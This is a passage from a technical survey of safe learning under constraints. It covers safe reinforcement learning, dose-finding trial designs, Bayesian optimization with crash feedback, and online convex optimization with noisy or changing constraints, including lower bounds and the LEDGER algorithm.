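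Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, replaces the known safe action with several other assumptions.

- The probability of the label "safe" is $\mu(\phi^\top w)$, where $\mu$ is a known increasing function such as the logistic, $\phi$ is a known list of features of the state and action, and $w$ is unknown.
- The slope of $\mu$ is never below some positive number $\xi$.
- Similar states and actions have similar features, with a known bound on the difference.
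- The learner knows a conservative policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed, under which the state changes by at most a fixed distance per step. The more its actions differ from this policy, the further the state may move.

At each step, the learner computes two lower bounds on the safety score $\phi^\top w$, one by regression on the labels and one from the distance the state may have moved since the start of the episode. It takes the higher bound, then subtracts the largest drop in the score that could occur over the remaining steps. An action is acceptable if the result is at least $z$, a threshold chosen so that $\mu(z)$ is close to 1.

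Each remaining step is then safe with probability at least $\mu(z)$, and all $k$ remaining steps are safe with probability at least $\mu(z)^k$. (The printed theorem has $1-\mu(z)$ here, apparently a misprint.) For 50 steps to be safe with an overall probability of 95 percent, each step must be safe with probability 99.9 percent. At that level, matching one noisy value with $\sigma = 0.1$ would take nearly 100,000 logistic labels.

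The regression bound adds to the problem because its width is proportional to $1/\xi$. For logistic labels the slope of $\mu$ is $p(1-p)$, so if the learner visits actions with $p = 0.01$, $\xi$ is at most 0.0099. Fisher information suggests that the width need only grow like $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With the usual noise scale of 1/2 for yes-or-no signals, the bound at $p = 0.01$ is about five times wider than that, so the learner needs about 25 times as many labels to reach the same width. This is presumably why the learner relies on the other bound early in training.

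Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 random 20 by 20 grid worlds. Each episode lasted 50 steps, and a move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time. The table gives averages, with reward measured relative to that of a learner that ignores safety.

| Learner | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Moves at random | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Fits a linear model to the labels | 0.73 | 18.3 |
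| Checks only the current step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead removed the last few unsafe actions but reduced the reward by about 12 percent. The linear model, which treats a label as if it were a noisy value, did badly on both safety and reward. The grid worlds were built to follow the assumed label model, so the experiment does not test what happens when that model is wrong. The theory covers only safety and does not bound regret.

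### Toxicity in dose-finding trials

Doctors looking for the right dose of a new cancer drug face the same shortage of information. In a phase I trial, they give small groups of patients increasing doses and record whether each patient has a serious side effect (a dose-limiting toxicity). The probability of such a toxicity rises with the dose. An "unsafe" label here records harm that occurred, unlike the inspector's label, which was only an opinion about harm.

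Most phase I trial designs aim for a dose at which between a fifth and a third of patients have a toxicity, mainly because oncologists have traditionally expected chemotherapy to work better at higher doses. This target also makes the labels more useful, since each patient provides 19 times as much information at a toxicity rate of 25 percent as at 1 percent. At 1 percent, doctors would expect one case per hundred patients, and many phase I trials enroll only a few dozen.

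The traditional "3+3" design uses very little of it. Doctors treat three patients at a dose. If none has a toxic reaction, they raise the dose. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose and raise it only if none of the new patients has a reaction. Under this rule, doctors raise the dose 60 percent of the time when the current dose harms 25 percent of patients, and 17 percent of the time when it harms half of them.

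O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed an alternative in 1990, the continual reassessment method. It fits one curve to the labels from all doses and gives the next patient the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. This resembles the regression that Sridharan and Yoo use, except that the target is an accepted rate of harm. Theorists usually study whether such designs converge to the right dose rather than how much regret they incur.

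### Learning from failures

Engineers who tune software or robots can often tolerate a limited number of failures. Much of this work uses Bayesian optimization, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, distinguish three versions. In safe Bayesian optimization every trial must satisfy the constraint, and in constrained Bayesian optimization only the final choice must. With crash constraints, a failed trial returns only the fact that it failed. The three methods below allow failures and have no regret bound, so the evidence for them is experimental.

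In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Max-Value Entropy Search*, Perrone, Shcherbatyi and colleagues (2019) ran the same methods with labels and with real-valued constraint feedback. They tuned machine-learning models on ten problems, with limits on model size or on one type of error, and repeated each run 20 times. About half of all settings satisfied the constraint, and the best setting overall never did. Their own method, cMES, picks the trial expected to give the most information about the best achievable value. An older method, cEI, multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the constraint holds.

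| Method | Trials that broke the constraint, labels | Trials that broke the constraint, numbers |
|---|---|---|
| cMES | 53.3% | 44.6% |
| cEI | 40.4% | 40.8% |
| Random search | 49.8% | 49.8% |

Observing numeric constraint values instead of safe-or-unsafe labels reduced the failures of cMES by about a sixth and made no difference to cEI. So the benefit of observing values depended on the method, at least on these problems.

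In the table, the learner sees a setting's performance even when the setting breaks the constraint. When Perrone and colleagues hid the performance of failed trials, the failure rate fell from 53.3 to 46.8 percent for cMES and from 40.4 to 33.0 percent for cEI. The best settings overall broke the constraint, so good results from failed trials drew the search toward settings that fail. cMES also found better settings when it did not see those results.

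In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020), Marco, Baumann and colleagues model the constraint separately from performance and combine two kinds of data. After a success, the model receives a noisy constraint value, which must lie below a threshold $c$. After a failure, it receives only a label showing that the value was above $c$. The threshold is also unknown, and the model estimates it from the data. A common alternative is to give every failed trial a fixed bad score, but someone has to choose that score, and it creates a cliff in the performance function. A Gaussian process models the cliff poorly because it assumes smooth changes.

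On three benchmark functions, with 100 trials per run and 100 runs, the method kept 78, 69 and 79 percent of its trials safe. The best fixed or adaptive penalty kept 53, 65 and 70 percent safe. A method that used only labels was safer, at 86, 81 and 96 percent, but it searched only near its starting point and ended with worse solutions on two of the three functions. SafeOpt could be run only on the two-dimensional function, where it made no unsafe trials and never left its initial safe region. The paper's "regret" is the gap between the last trial's value and the best possible value, so it excludes losses on earlier trials.

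Marco and colleagues then used the method to teach a four-legged robot to jump. Higher jumps need more current, but too much current shuts down the motors in mid-jump, and nobody knew the exact limit. The learner adjusted four controller settings over 50 jumps, and ten of them failed in the region of high gains. Its best jump reached 0.784 meters, compared with 0.65 meters after manual tuning. The paper reports an improvement of about 34 percent, which is correct if jumps are measured from the robot's resting height of 0.25 meters. Measured from the ground, the improvement is 21 percent. The model's estimate of the current limit was about 112 amperes, and the best jump used about 104.

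Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, also remove the numerical performance score. A person watches two trials, says which was better, and can report that a trial crashed. Their method, CrashPBO, turns each crash into a set of comparisons in which the crashed trial loses to every successful one. Ten successes and four crashes therefore add 40 comparisons. The method needs no separate model of the constraint.

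In simulations where about half the settings led to a crash, the benefit depended on how the learner chose the pairs.

| Each new trial competes with | Crashes per trial, preferences only | Crashes per trial, with crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| the best trial so far | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| the previous trial | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| another new trial | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The top row shows the 63 percent reduction that the paper highlights. The reduction in the bottom row is only a third. In all three cases, final performance was slightly better with crash reports.

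CrashPBO was also tested on three robots. In 20 trials with a swinging pendulum, 4 swing-ups failed, compared with 8 when the person gave only preferences, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a weight on the pendulum, 6 failed with CrashPBO and 8 with preferences alone. When a quadcopter was learning backflips, the median trial took 75 seconds with a crash and 25 without, so avoiding crashes saved time as well as wear. Users of a one-wheeled robot also reported a "crash" when it only turned too slowly. The label then meant that the user disliked the result, which is convenient for tuning but no longer describes a safety limit.

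Menn and colleagues state that CrashPBO does not guarantee safety. They also ran SafeOpt, which guarantees safety if its assumptions hold. With the correct model settings, SafeOpt rarely crashed but performed no better than random search. On standard test functions, where the experimenters had to guess those settings, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO.

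## Noisy signals about changing constraints, 2026

Most of the guarantees so far depend on the constraint staying the same, so that every reading or label adds to what the learner knows about one function. In practice, limits often change. A power line can carry more current on a cold day than on a hot one, and a patient may tolerate a dose on Monday that makes her ill on Friday. The learner then faces a new constraint function $g_t$ in each round and has to act before receiving any information about it. It can still keep both regret and hard violation low if the feedback is exact, but not if it is noisy, as Aggarwal explains in a September 2026 paper.

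### Exact values after each round

Suppose first that the learner sees the exact value and subgradient of $g_t$ at the action it just played. It can't avoid every violation, so the goal is to keep the hard violation small. Regret is measured against the best fixed action that satisfies every constraint.

For years, the best methods that did not assume Slater's condition (some action that satisfies the constraints with room to spare) had regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and hard violation of order $T^{3/4}$. In 2024, Sinha and Vaze, in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, reduced the violation to order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ at the same regret. Their learner keeps a running total $Q_t$ of the positive parts of the constraint values. Unlike the weight in the primal-dual methods of 2012 to 2017, this total never falls, so safe rounds cannot cancel unsafe ones.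 In each round, the learner takes a gradient step on

$$f_t(x) + \lambda e^{\lambda Q_t}\,[g_t(x)]_+, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{T}},$$

with step sizes that adapt to the gradients seen so far. The penalty therefore grows exponentially with past violation. If we rescale the functions so that none varies by more than 1/2 over the action set, the analysis gives

$$R_T + \tfrac12 e^{Q_T/(2\sqrt{T})} \le \sqrt{T} + 1 .$$

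The exponential is positive, so the regret is at most $\sqrt{T}+1$. The bound on the violation must again allow for regret as low as $-T/2$. The 2012 analysis had a squared sum in place of the exponential, and taking the square root gave a violation of order $T^{3/4}$. Taking the logarithm here reduces that to order $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

After 10,000 rounds, the bounds in the original units are 202 for regret and about 4,240 for hard violation, if the losses and constraints have slopes of at most 1 and the set has diameter 1. The violation bound is large, but it is below 10,000, the limit that no learner's hard violation can exceed in this setting.

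*Beyond $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) reduces the violation further by accepting more regret. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on dimension, its method can achieve regret of order $T^{3/4}$ with violation of order $T^{1/4}$, though the computation per round grows like $T^d$. Another line of work uses the projection method from the first section, which requires seeing each constraint function in full. Aggarwal, Sarkar and Sinha proved in 2026 that this approach keeps both regret and hard violation at order $\sqrt{T}$ in any fixed dimension.

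In two dimensions, the $T^{1/3}$ bound of Balasundaram and colleagues on the violation comes to about 86 in the example above. In March 2026 they conjectured that the true figure in two dimensions is a constant. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constrained Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026), from July, concerns a lower bound for the same method. For learners with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the best general lower bound on the violation that Balasundaram and colleagues cite is of order $\sqrt{d}$, which does not grow with $T$.

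### Budget violation

Aggarwal keeps the adversarial losses, the changing constraints and the benchmark, but adds noise. After each round, the learner receives noisy estimates of the loss gradient, the constraint gradient and the constraint value at the action it played. Each estimate is correct on average and has bounded variance, and $\sigma$ bounds the standard deviation of the error in the constraint value. The errors need not follow any fixed distribution.

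What the learner can guarantee now depends on how we count violations. Aggarwal's budget violation is the largest total overspend over any run of consecutive rounds:

$$W_T = \max_{a \le b}\,\bigl[\,g_a(x_a) + g_{a+1}(x_{a+1}) + \dots + g_b(x_b)\,\bigr]_+ ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the first and last rounds of the run.

The budget violation is only 1 for the alternating values $-1, +1, -1, +1, \dots$ from the first section, because no run of rounds overspends by more than one unit. If the learner underspends by 1 for a hundred rounds and then overspends by 1 for a hundred, the plain sum is 0, but the budget violation is 100, because the run can start after the early savings.

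This measure suits a battery that starts full, drains with overspending and recharges with underspending, up to its capacity. The battery covers every overspend exactly when its capacity is at least $W_T$. Budget violation is the wrong measure when each unsafe round causes separate harm. The primal-dual method that swung between doses 0 and 1 had a budget violation of at most about 170, although it gave an overdose in half of the 10,000 rounds.

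### A faulty meter or a moving limit

Aggarwal proves that regret and hard violation cannot both stay sublinear when the noise has no fixed distribution. The proof uses two versions of the dose example that produce the same readings. The loss is $-x$, the actions range from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the smaller of $\sigma$ and $1/2$.

- **Faulty meter.** The constraint is $x - \tfrac12 \le 0$ in every round. A fair coin decides whether the reading is too high or too low by $s$.
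- **Moving limit.** The readings are exact, but a fair coin decides in each round whether the constraint is $x - \tfrac12 + s \le 0$ or $x - \tfrac12 - s \le 0$.

In both versions, the learner observes $x_t - \tfrac12$ plus or minus $s$, and the gradients are the same. Nothing it observes depends on the version, so its actions have the same probability distribution in both.

Write $y_t = x_t - \tfrac12$. With the faulty meter, the best safe action is $\tfrac12$, and the regret against it is $-\sum_t y_t$. With the moving limit, the learner chooses $x_t$ before the coin falls, so its expected violation in the round is

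$$V(y_t) = \tfrac12\bigl([y_t - s]_+ + [y_t + s]_+\bigr).$$

The learner wants $y_t$ to be high in the first case and low in the second. To combine the two, take twice the violation and subtract $y$:

$$-y + 2V(y) = \max\{s, |y|\} \ge s .$$

This is easy to check. For $y$ between $-s$ and $s$, only the second positive part counts, and the left side is $-y + y + s = s$. For $y$ above $s$ it is $y$, and for $y$ below $-s$ it is $-y$. Since the actions have the same distribution in both cases, we can add this up over all rounds and take averages:

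$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret, faulty meter}] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{hard violation, moving limit}] \ge sT .$$

If both quantities were below $sT/3$, the left side would be less than $sT$. So at least one of them is at least $sT/3 \ge \min\{\sigma, 1\}\,T/6$.

For $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, $sT/3$ is 333. A learner that plays one dose throughout can reach this bound but not beat it.

| Dose in every round | Regret, faulty meter | Expected hard violation, moving limit |
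|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.467 | 333 | 333 |
| 0.500 | 0 | 500 |

Averaging does not help, because the average reading places the limit at $\tfrac12$ in both cases. Exact feedback shows that the limit itself is moving, so the learner can choose $\tfrac12 - s$, the largest dose that is safe in every round.

### When the learner knows the noise

The argument requires the distribution of the errors to differ between the two versions, so it may not apply to a learner that knows how its meter's errors are distributed. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, and the constraint is $x - \tfrac12 + \zeta_t \le 0$, where $\zeta_t$ is a random shift drawn afresh each round. The largest dose that is always safe is $\tfrac12$ minus the largest value $\zeta_t$ can take. The learner sees only $\zeta_t$ plus Gaussian noise, but with enough readings it can in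 principle work out how the shifts are distributed.

Aggarwal proves that this takes an extremely long time. The proof compares two distributions of the shift $\zeta$ that have different largest values but many equal moments (the averages of $\zeta$, $\zeta^2$, $\zeta^3$ and so on). In the simplest pair, the shift is always 0 under the first distribution and $\pm s$ with equal probability under the second, where $s$ is the size of the largest shift. The means are equal, so the learner has to notice that the readings vary slightly more under the second distribution.

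The next pair of distributions is harder to tell apart. The first puts probability one half on each of $\pm 0.887s$, and the second puts probability 0.393 on each of $\pm s$ and the remaining 0.214 on 0. They have the same mean, variance and third moment, so the learner has to estimate the average fourth power of the shifts from noisy observations.

Aggarwal's construction continues this sequence using Chebyshev polynomials. The table gives values for $\sigma = 0.1$ and $s = 0.05$. Its last column gives a number of readings that, by Aggarwal's bound, is too few for any test to separate the two distributions reliably.

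| Moments that agree | Difference between the largest safe doses | Readings that are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0057 | 512 |
| 5 | 0.0015 | 245,760 |
| 7 | 0.0007 | about 220 million |

With each step down the table, the difference in safe doses shrinks by a modest factor while the number of readings grows by a far larger one. A learner that cannot separate the two distributions must choose between a low dose, which adds regret if the larger shifts never come, and a higher dose, which breaks the constraint if they do. It can't dismiss the largest shift as rare, because each distribution gives its largest value a probability of at least one third.

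If the number of matching moments grows slowly with $T$, either the regret or the hard violation must be at least of order

$$\min\{\sigma, 1\}\; T \left(\frac{\log\log T}{\log T}\right)^2 .$$

This rules out keeping both at order $T^{0.99}$, or at any other power of $T$ below 1, but not at slightly sublinear rates such as $T/\log T$. The result concerns very long games. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, the simplest pair, with $s$ chosen for that number of rounds, gives a lower bound of only about 8, compared with 333 when the learner does not know the noise.

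### The logarithm in the budget

Budget violation is easier to control because errors of opposite sign can cancel, but noise still slows learning. Aggarwal compares two fixed constraints with the same slope $\rho$, a small positive number. The lenient constraint is $\rho(x - 1) \le 0$, so every dose is safe and 1 is the best. The strict constraint is $\rho x \le 0$, so only 0 is safe. Subtracting $\rho x_t$ from a reading leaves Gaussian noise around $-\rho$ under the lenient constraint and around 0 under the strict one. The learner needs on the order of $\sigma^2/\rho^2$ readings to tell these two averages apart.

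Let $Z$ be the average of $1 - x_t$ over the game, let $R$ be the expected regret under the lenient constraint, and let $W$ be the expected budget violation under the strict one. Under the lenient constraint, each round adds $1 - x_t$ to the regret, so the expected value of $Z$ is $R/T$. Under the strict constraint, every positive dose exceeds the budget and no other round offsets the excess, so the budget violation is $\rho\sum_t x_t$ and the expected value of $Z$ is $1 - W/(\rho T)$. Good performance therefore requires $Z$ to be near 0 under the lenient constraint and near 1 under the strict one.

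The learner can achieve this only if its readings differ enough between the two cases. A standard comparison of Gaussian distributions, followed by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

$$1 - \frac{W}{\rho T} \le e^{T\rho^2/(2\sigma^2)} \sqrt{\frac{R}{T}} .$$

Now suppose that the learner guarantees a budget violation of at most $B$ on every problem of this kind. Setting $\rho = 2B/T$ makes the left side at least $1/2$, and solving for $R$ gives

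$$R \ge \frac{T}{4}\exp\Bigl(-\frac{4B^2}{\sigma^2 T}\Bigr).$$

If $B$ is a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, the exponential is a constant and the regret is linear in $T$. For the regret to fall to order $\sqrt{T}$, the exponent must grow like $\log T$, so $B$ must be at least of order $\sigma\sqrt{T\log T}$. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, a learner that guarantees a budget violation of at most 5 has a worst-case regret of at least 920. If it allows a violation of up to 10, the lower bound drops to 46.

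The extra logarithm arises because mistaking the lenient constraint for the strict one can add regret of order $T$. With a budget of order $\sqrt{T}$, the learner makes this mistake with a probability that does not shrink as $T$ grows, so it needs a somewhat larger budget to make the mistake rarer. The bound holds even for the plain sum of constraint values, and even if the learner knows the loss and all gradients exactly.

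### LEDGER

Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, matches this lower bound. Like the method of Sinha and Vaze, it keeps a running balance $Q_t$ and turns it into an exponential weight on the constraint gradient. Write $\tilde p_t$ and $\tilde q_t$ for the noisy gradients of the loss and the constraint, and $\bar v_t$ for the noisy constraint value after truncation. One round is

$$w_t = \alpha\bigl(e^{\alpha Q_{t-1}} - 1\bigr),$$

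$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{X}}\bigl[x_t - \eta_t(\tilde p_t + w_t \tilde q_t)\bigr],$$

$$Q_t = \bigl[Q_{t-1} + \bar v_t - r_t\bigr]_+ ,$$

where $\alpha$ is of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$, $\eta_t$ is a step size and $r_t$ is a small amount that the learner subtracts from the balance. Most of the differences from the exact-feedback method are responses to noise.

Sinha and Vaze add up the positive parts of the constraint values. With noisy readings, this would count violations that never happened, about 400 units in the first section's example of a learner exactly on the limit. LEDGER adds up signed readings instead, so that errors can cancel. The learner resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so slack in early rounds cannot offset later violations. This matches the definition of budget violation, in which a run of rounds can start at any point.

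Resets could distort the balance, since noise triggers them often when the balance is near zero. The weight $w_t$ is the slope of the function $e^{\alpha y} - \alpha y - 1$ at $y = Q_{t-1}$. This slope is zero at $y = 0$, so a reset changes the function only at second order. Sinha and Vaze's exponential has a positive slope at zero, so in the same proof each reset would add a first-order term.

The weight also depends only on earlier rounds. If the learner computed it from the current reading, the errors in that reading and in the current gradient could be correlated, and the product of the weight and the gradient would no longer be right on average.

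LEDGER truncates each reading to the range from $-1/\alpha$ to $1/\alpha$, because a single extreme reading could otherwise make $e^{\alpha Q}$ very large. With truncation, one round can multiply $e^{\alpha Q}$ by at most $e$, or about 2.7. The theorem therefore requires only bounded variance and allows occasional very large errors.

The subtraction $r_t$ adapts an idea from *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, which applies it to constraints that the learner observes exactly. Earlier methods relied on Slater's condition to keep the weight from growing too large, and their violation bounds got worse as the slack shrank. Lowering the balance by a chosen amount each round also limits the weight, but doesn't require any slack. One part of $r_t$ compensates for the bias from truncation, and the other compensates for the smaller steps that a large weight requires.

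LEDGER has expected regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and expected budget violation of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The learner doesn't need a baseline action and projects only onto the known action set. If it doesn't know $T$, it can keep both rates by restarting the algorithm on blocks of doubling length. For a fixed noise level, no algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ can have a budget violation of a lower order.

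The constants in Aggarwal's bound on the budget violation are large. If the action set has diameter 1 and the slopes and noise level are at most 1, the bound exceeds the trivial maximum of $T$ until round 12,607. After a million rounds it is about 130,000, or 13 percent of the maximum. Aggarwal writes that the bounds are "not safety certificates at moderate horizons".

The dose example suggests that loose proofs do not fully explain this. With a fixed limit at 0.5, noise of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the prescribed $\alpha$ is about 0.0078. The learner starts lowering the dose from 1 only when the weight exceeds 1, which requires a balance of about 626. On average the balance rises by less than 0.38 a round, because the learner exceeds the limit by 0.5 and subtracts at least 0.126. It therefore chooses the maximum dose for at least 1,600 rounds before lowering it, and exceeds the limit by a total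 of more than 800.

### Why a fixed constraint is easier

OSOCO, the 2024 algorithm for fixed linear constraints, also works from noisy values, but it keeps every round safe with high probability and has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. This is consistent with Aggarwal's lower bounds because OSOCO relies on two assumptions that the lower-bound examples violate.

Averaging noisy readings reveals where a fixed constraint crosses zero, but if the constraint changes between rounds, averaging reveals only the average constraint. The learner may come to know that $\tfrac12$ is safe on average, but a noisy reading does not reveal whether $\tfrac12$ was safe in round 817. Hard violation depends on whether each choice was safe in the round it was made. This is also why OSOCO's guarantee for constraints drawn at random holds only in expectation.

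OSOCO's other assumption is slack, which means that it requires a baseline strictly inside the limit and a known constraint value there. The budget lower bound uses fixed constraints, so a lack of change is not enough to avoid it. In Aggarwal's test, the safe action 0 lies exactly on the limit under the strict constraint $\rho x \le 0$. Knowing the constraint value at 0 would immediately reveal which constraint applies, since the value is $-\rho$ under the lenient constraint and 0 under the strict one.

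A learner can stay safe under a changing constraint if the feedback is exact and the changes are slow. Aggarwal cites a 2025 result by Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy in which the learner sees each constraint exactly after acting and never violates one. The result assumes a known safe starting point, a bound on how much the constraint changes from one round to the next, and some action with slack in every round.

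### Averages and realized costs

Two other papers from 2026 obtain positive results for random constraints by changing which quantity has to be safe. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) studies a multi-armed bandit, in which the learner has a finite list of actions and chooses a probability for each. The constraint values come from distributions that may change from round to round. Stradi and colleagues average the constraint over the randomness of both the draw and the learner's choice before taking the positive part. They point out that the positive parts of the realized values could add up to a violation that grows linearly with the number of rounds, even for the optimal strategy. For example, an action whose constraint value is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability is safe on average, but its hard violation after 10,000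 rounds is about 5,000.

They measure change by $C$, the total distance of the average constraints from one fixed reference. Their bounds on the averaged violation are of order $\sqrt{T} + C$, whether the learner sees the constraint values of all actions or only of the one it played. The regret bound, however, depends heavily on which of these the learner sees.

| What the learner observes about the constraints | Regret, up to logarithms | For $T = 10{,}000$ and $C = 50$, without constants |
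|---|---|---|
| Values of all actions | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 150 |
| Value of the played action only | $\sqrt{T} + C\sqrt{T}$ | 5,100 |

A learner that observes only the value of the action it plays must first spend about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds in total trying every action. When its estimate for an action uses so few readings, changes of total size $C$ can shift that estimate by roughly $C/\sqrt{T}$, and over $T$ rounds this error adds up to $C\sqrt{T}$. The bound becomes uninformative once $C$ reaches $\sqrt{T}$.

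For a drug, safety on average is a weak promise, since the harm falls on individual patients. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, constrain the realized cost instead. Before each round the learner sees a description of the patient, then picks a dose $a_t$ between 0 and 1. The toxicity that follows is

$$C_t = k(a_t)\,(c_t + \xi_t),$$

where $k$ is a known increasing function with $k(0) = 0$ and $k(1) = 1$, $c_t$ depends linearly on the patient's features with unknown weights, and $\xi_t$ is random. In each round, the probability that $C_t$ stays at or below a limit $\tau$ must be at least $1 - \delta$.

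This resembles the moving limit in Aggarwal's example. The randomness belongs to the patient, and the learner observes the resulting toxicity exactly. But the learner also knows a bound $\kappa$ on the scale of $\xi_t$, so it doesn't have to discover the worst shifts from data. It plays only doses for which

$$k(a)\Bigl(c_t + \kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Bigr) \le \tau ,$$

using a cautious estimate of $c_t$. For linear models, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms. The benchmark has to satisfy the same inequality, so if $\kappa$ is far too large, the regret does not include the benefit that patients lose through needlessly low doses.

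The model also makes small doses unusually informative. In the earlier example with an unknown slope, a small action gave little information because the signal shrank while the noise stayed the same. Here the randomness shrinks with the dose too. Dividing the observed toxicity by $k(a_t)$ gives $c_t + \xi_t$ at every positive dose, so the learner can start with very small doses and learn as fast as it would with large ones. Only a zero dose, which is always safe, gives no information.

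The margin can be large. Let $k(a) = a$, $c_t = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.1$. A limit on the average toxicity permits a dose of 0.5, at which half of the patients exceed the limit if the randomness is symmetric. With $\delta = 0.01$, the dose falls to 0.384, but up to 100 patients in 10,000 may still exceed the limit. The learner can make it 99 percent likely that none of the 10,000 exceeds the limit by setting $\delta$ to one in a million, which lowers the dose to 0.328.
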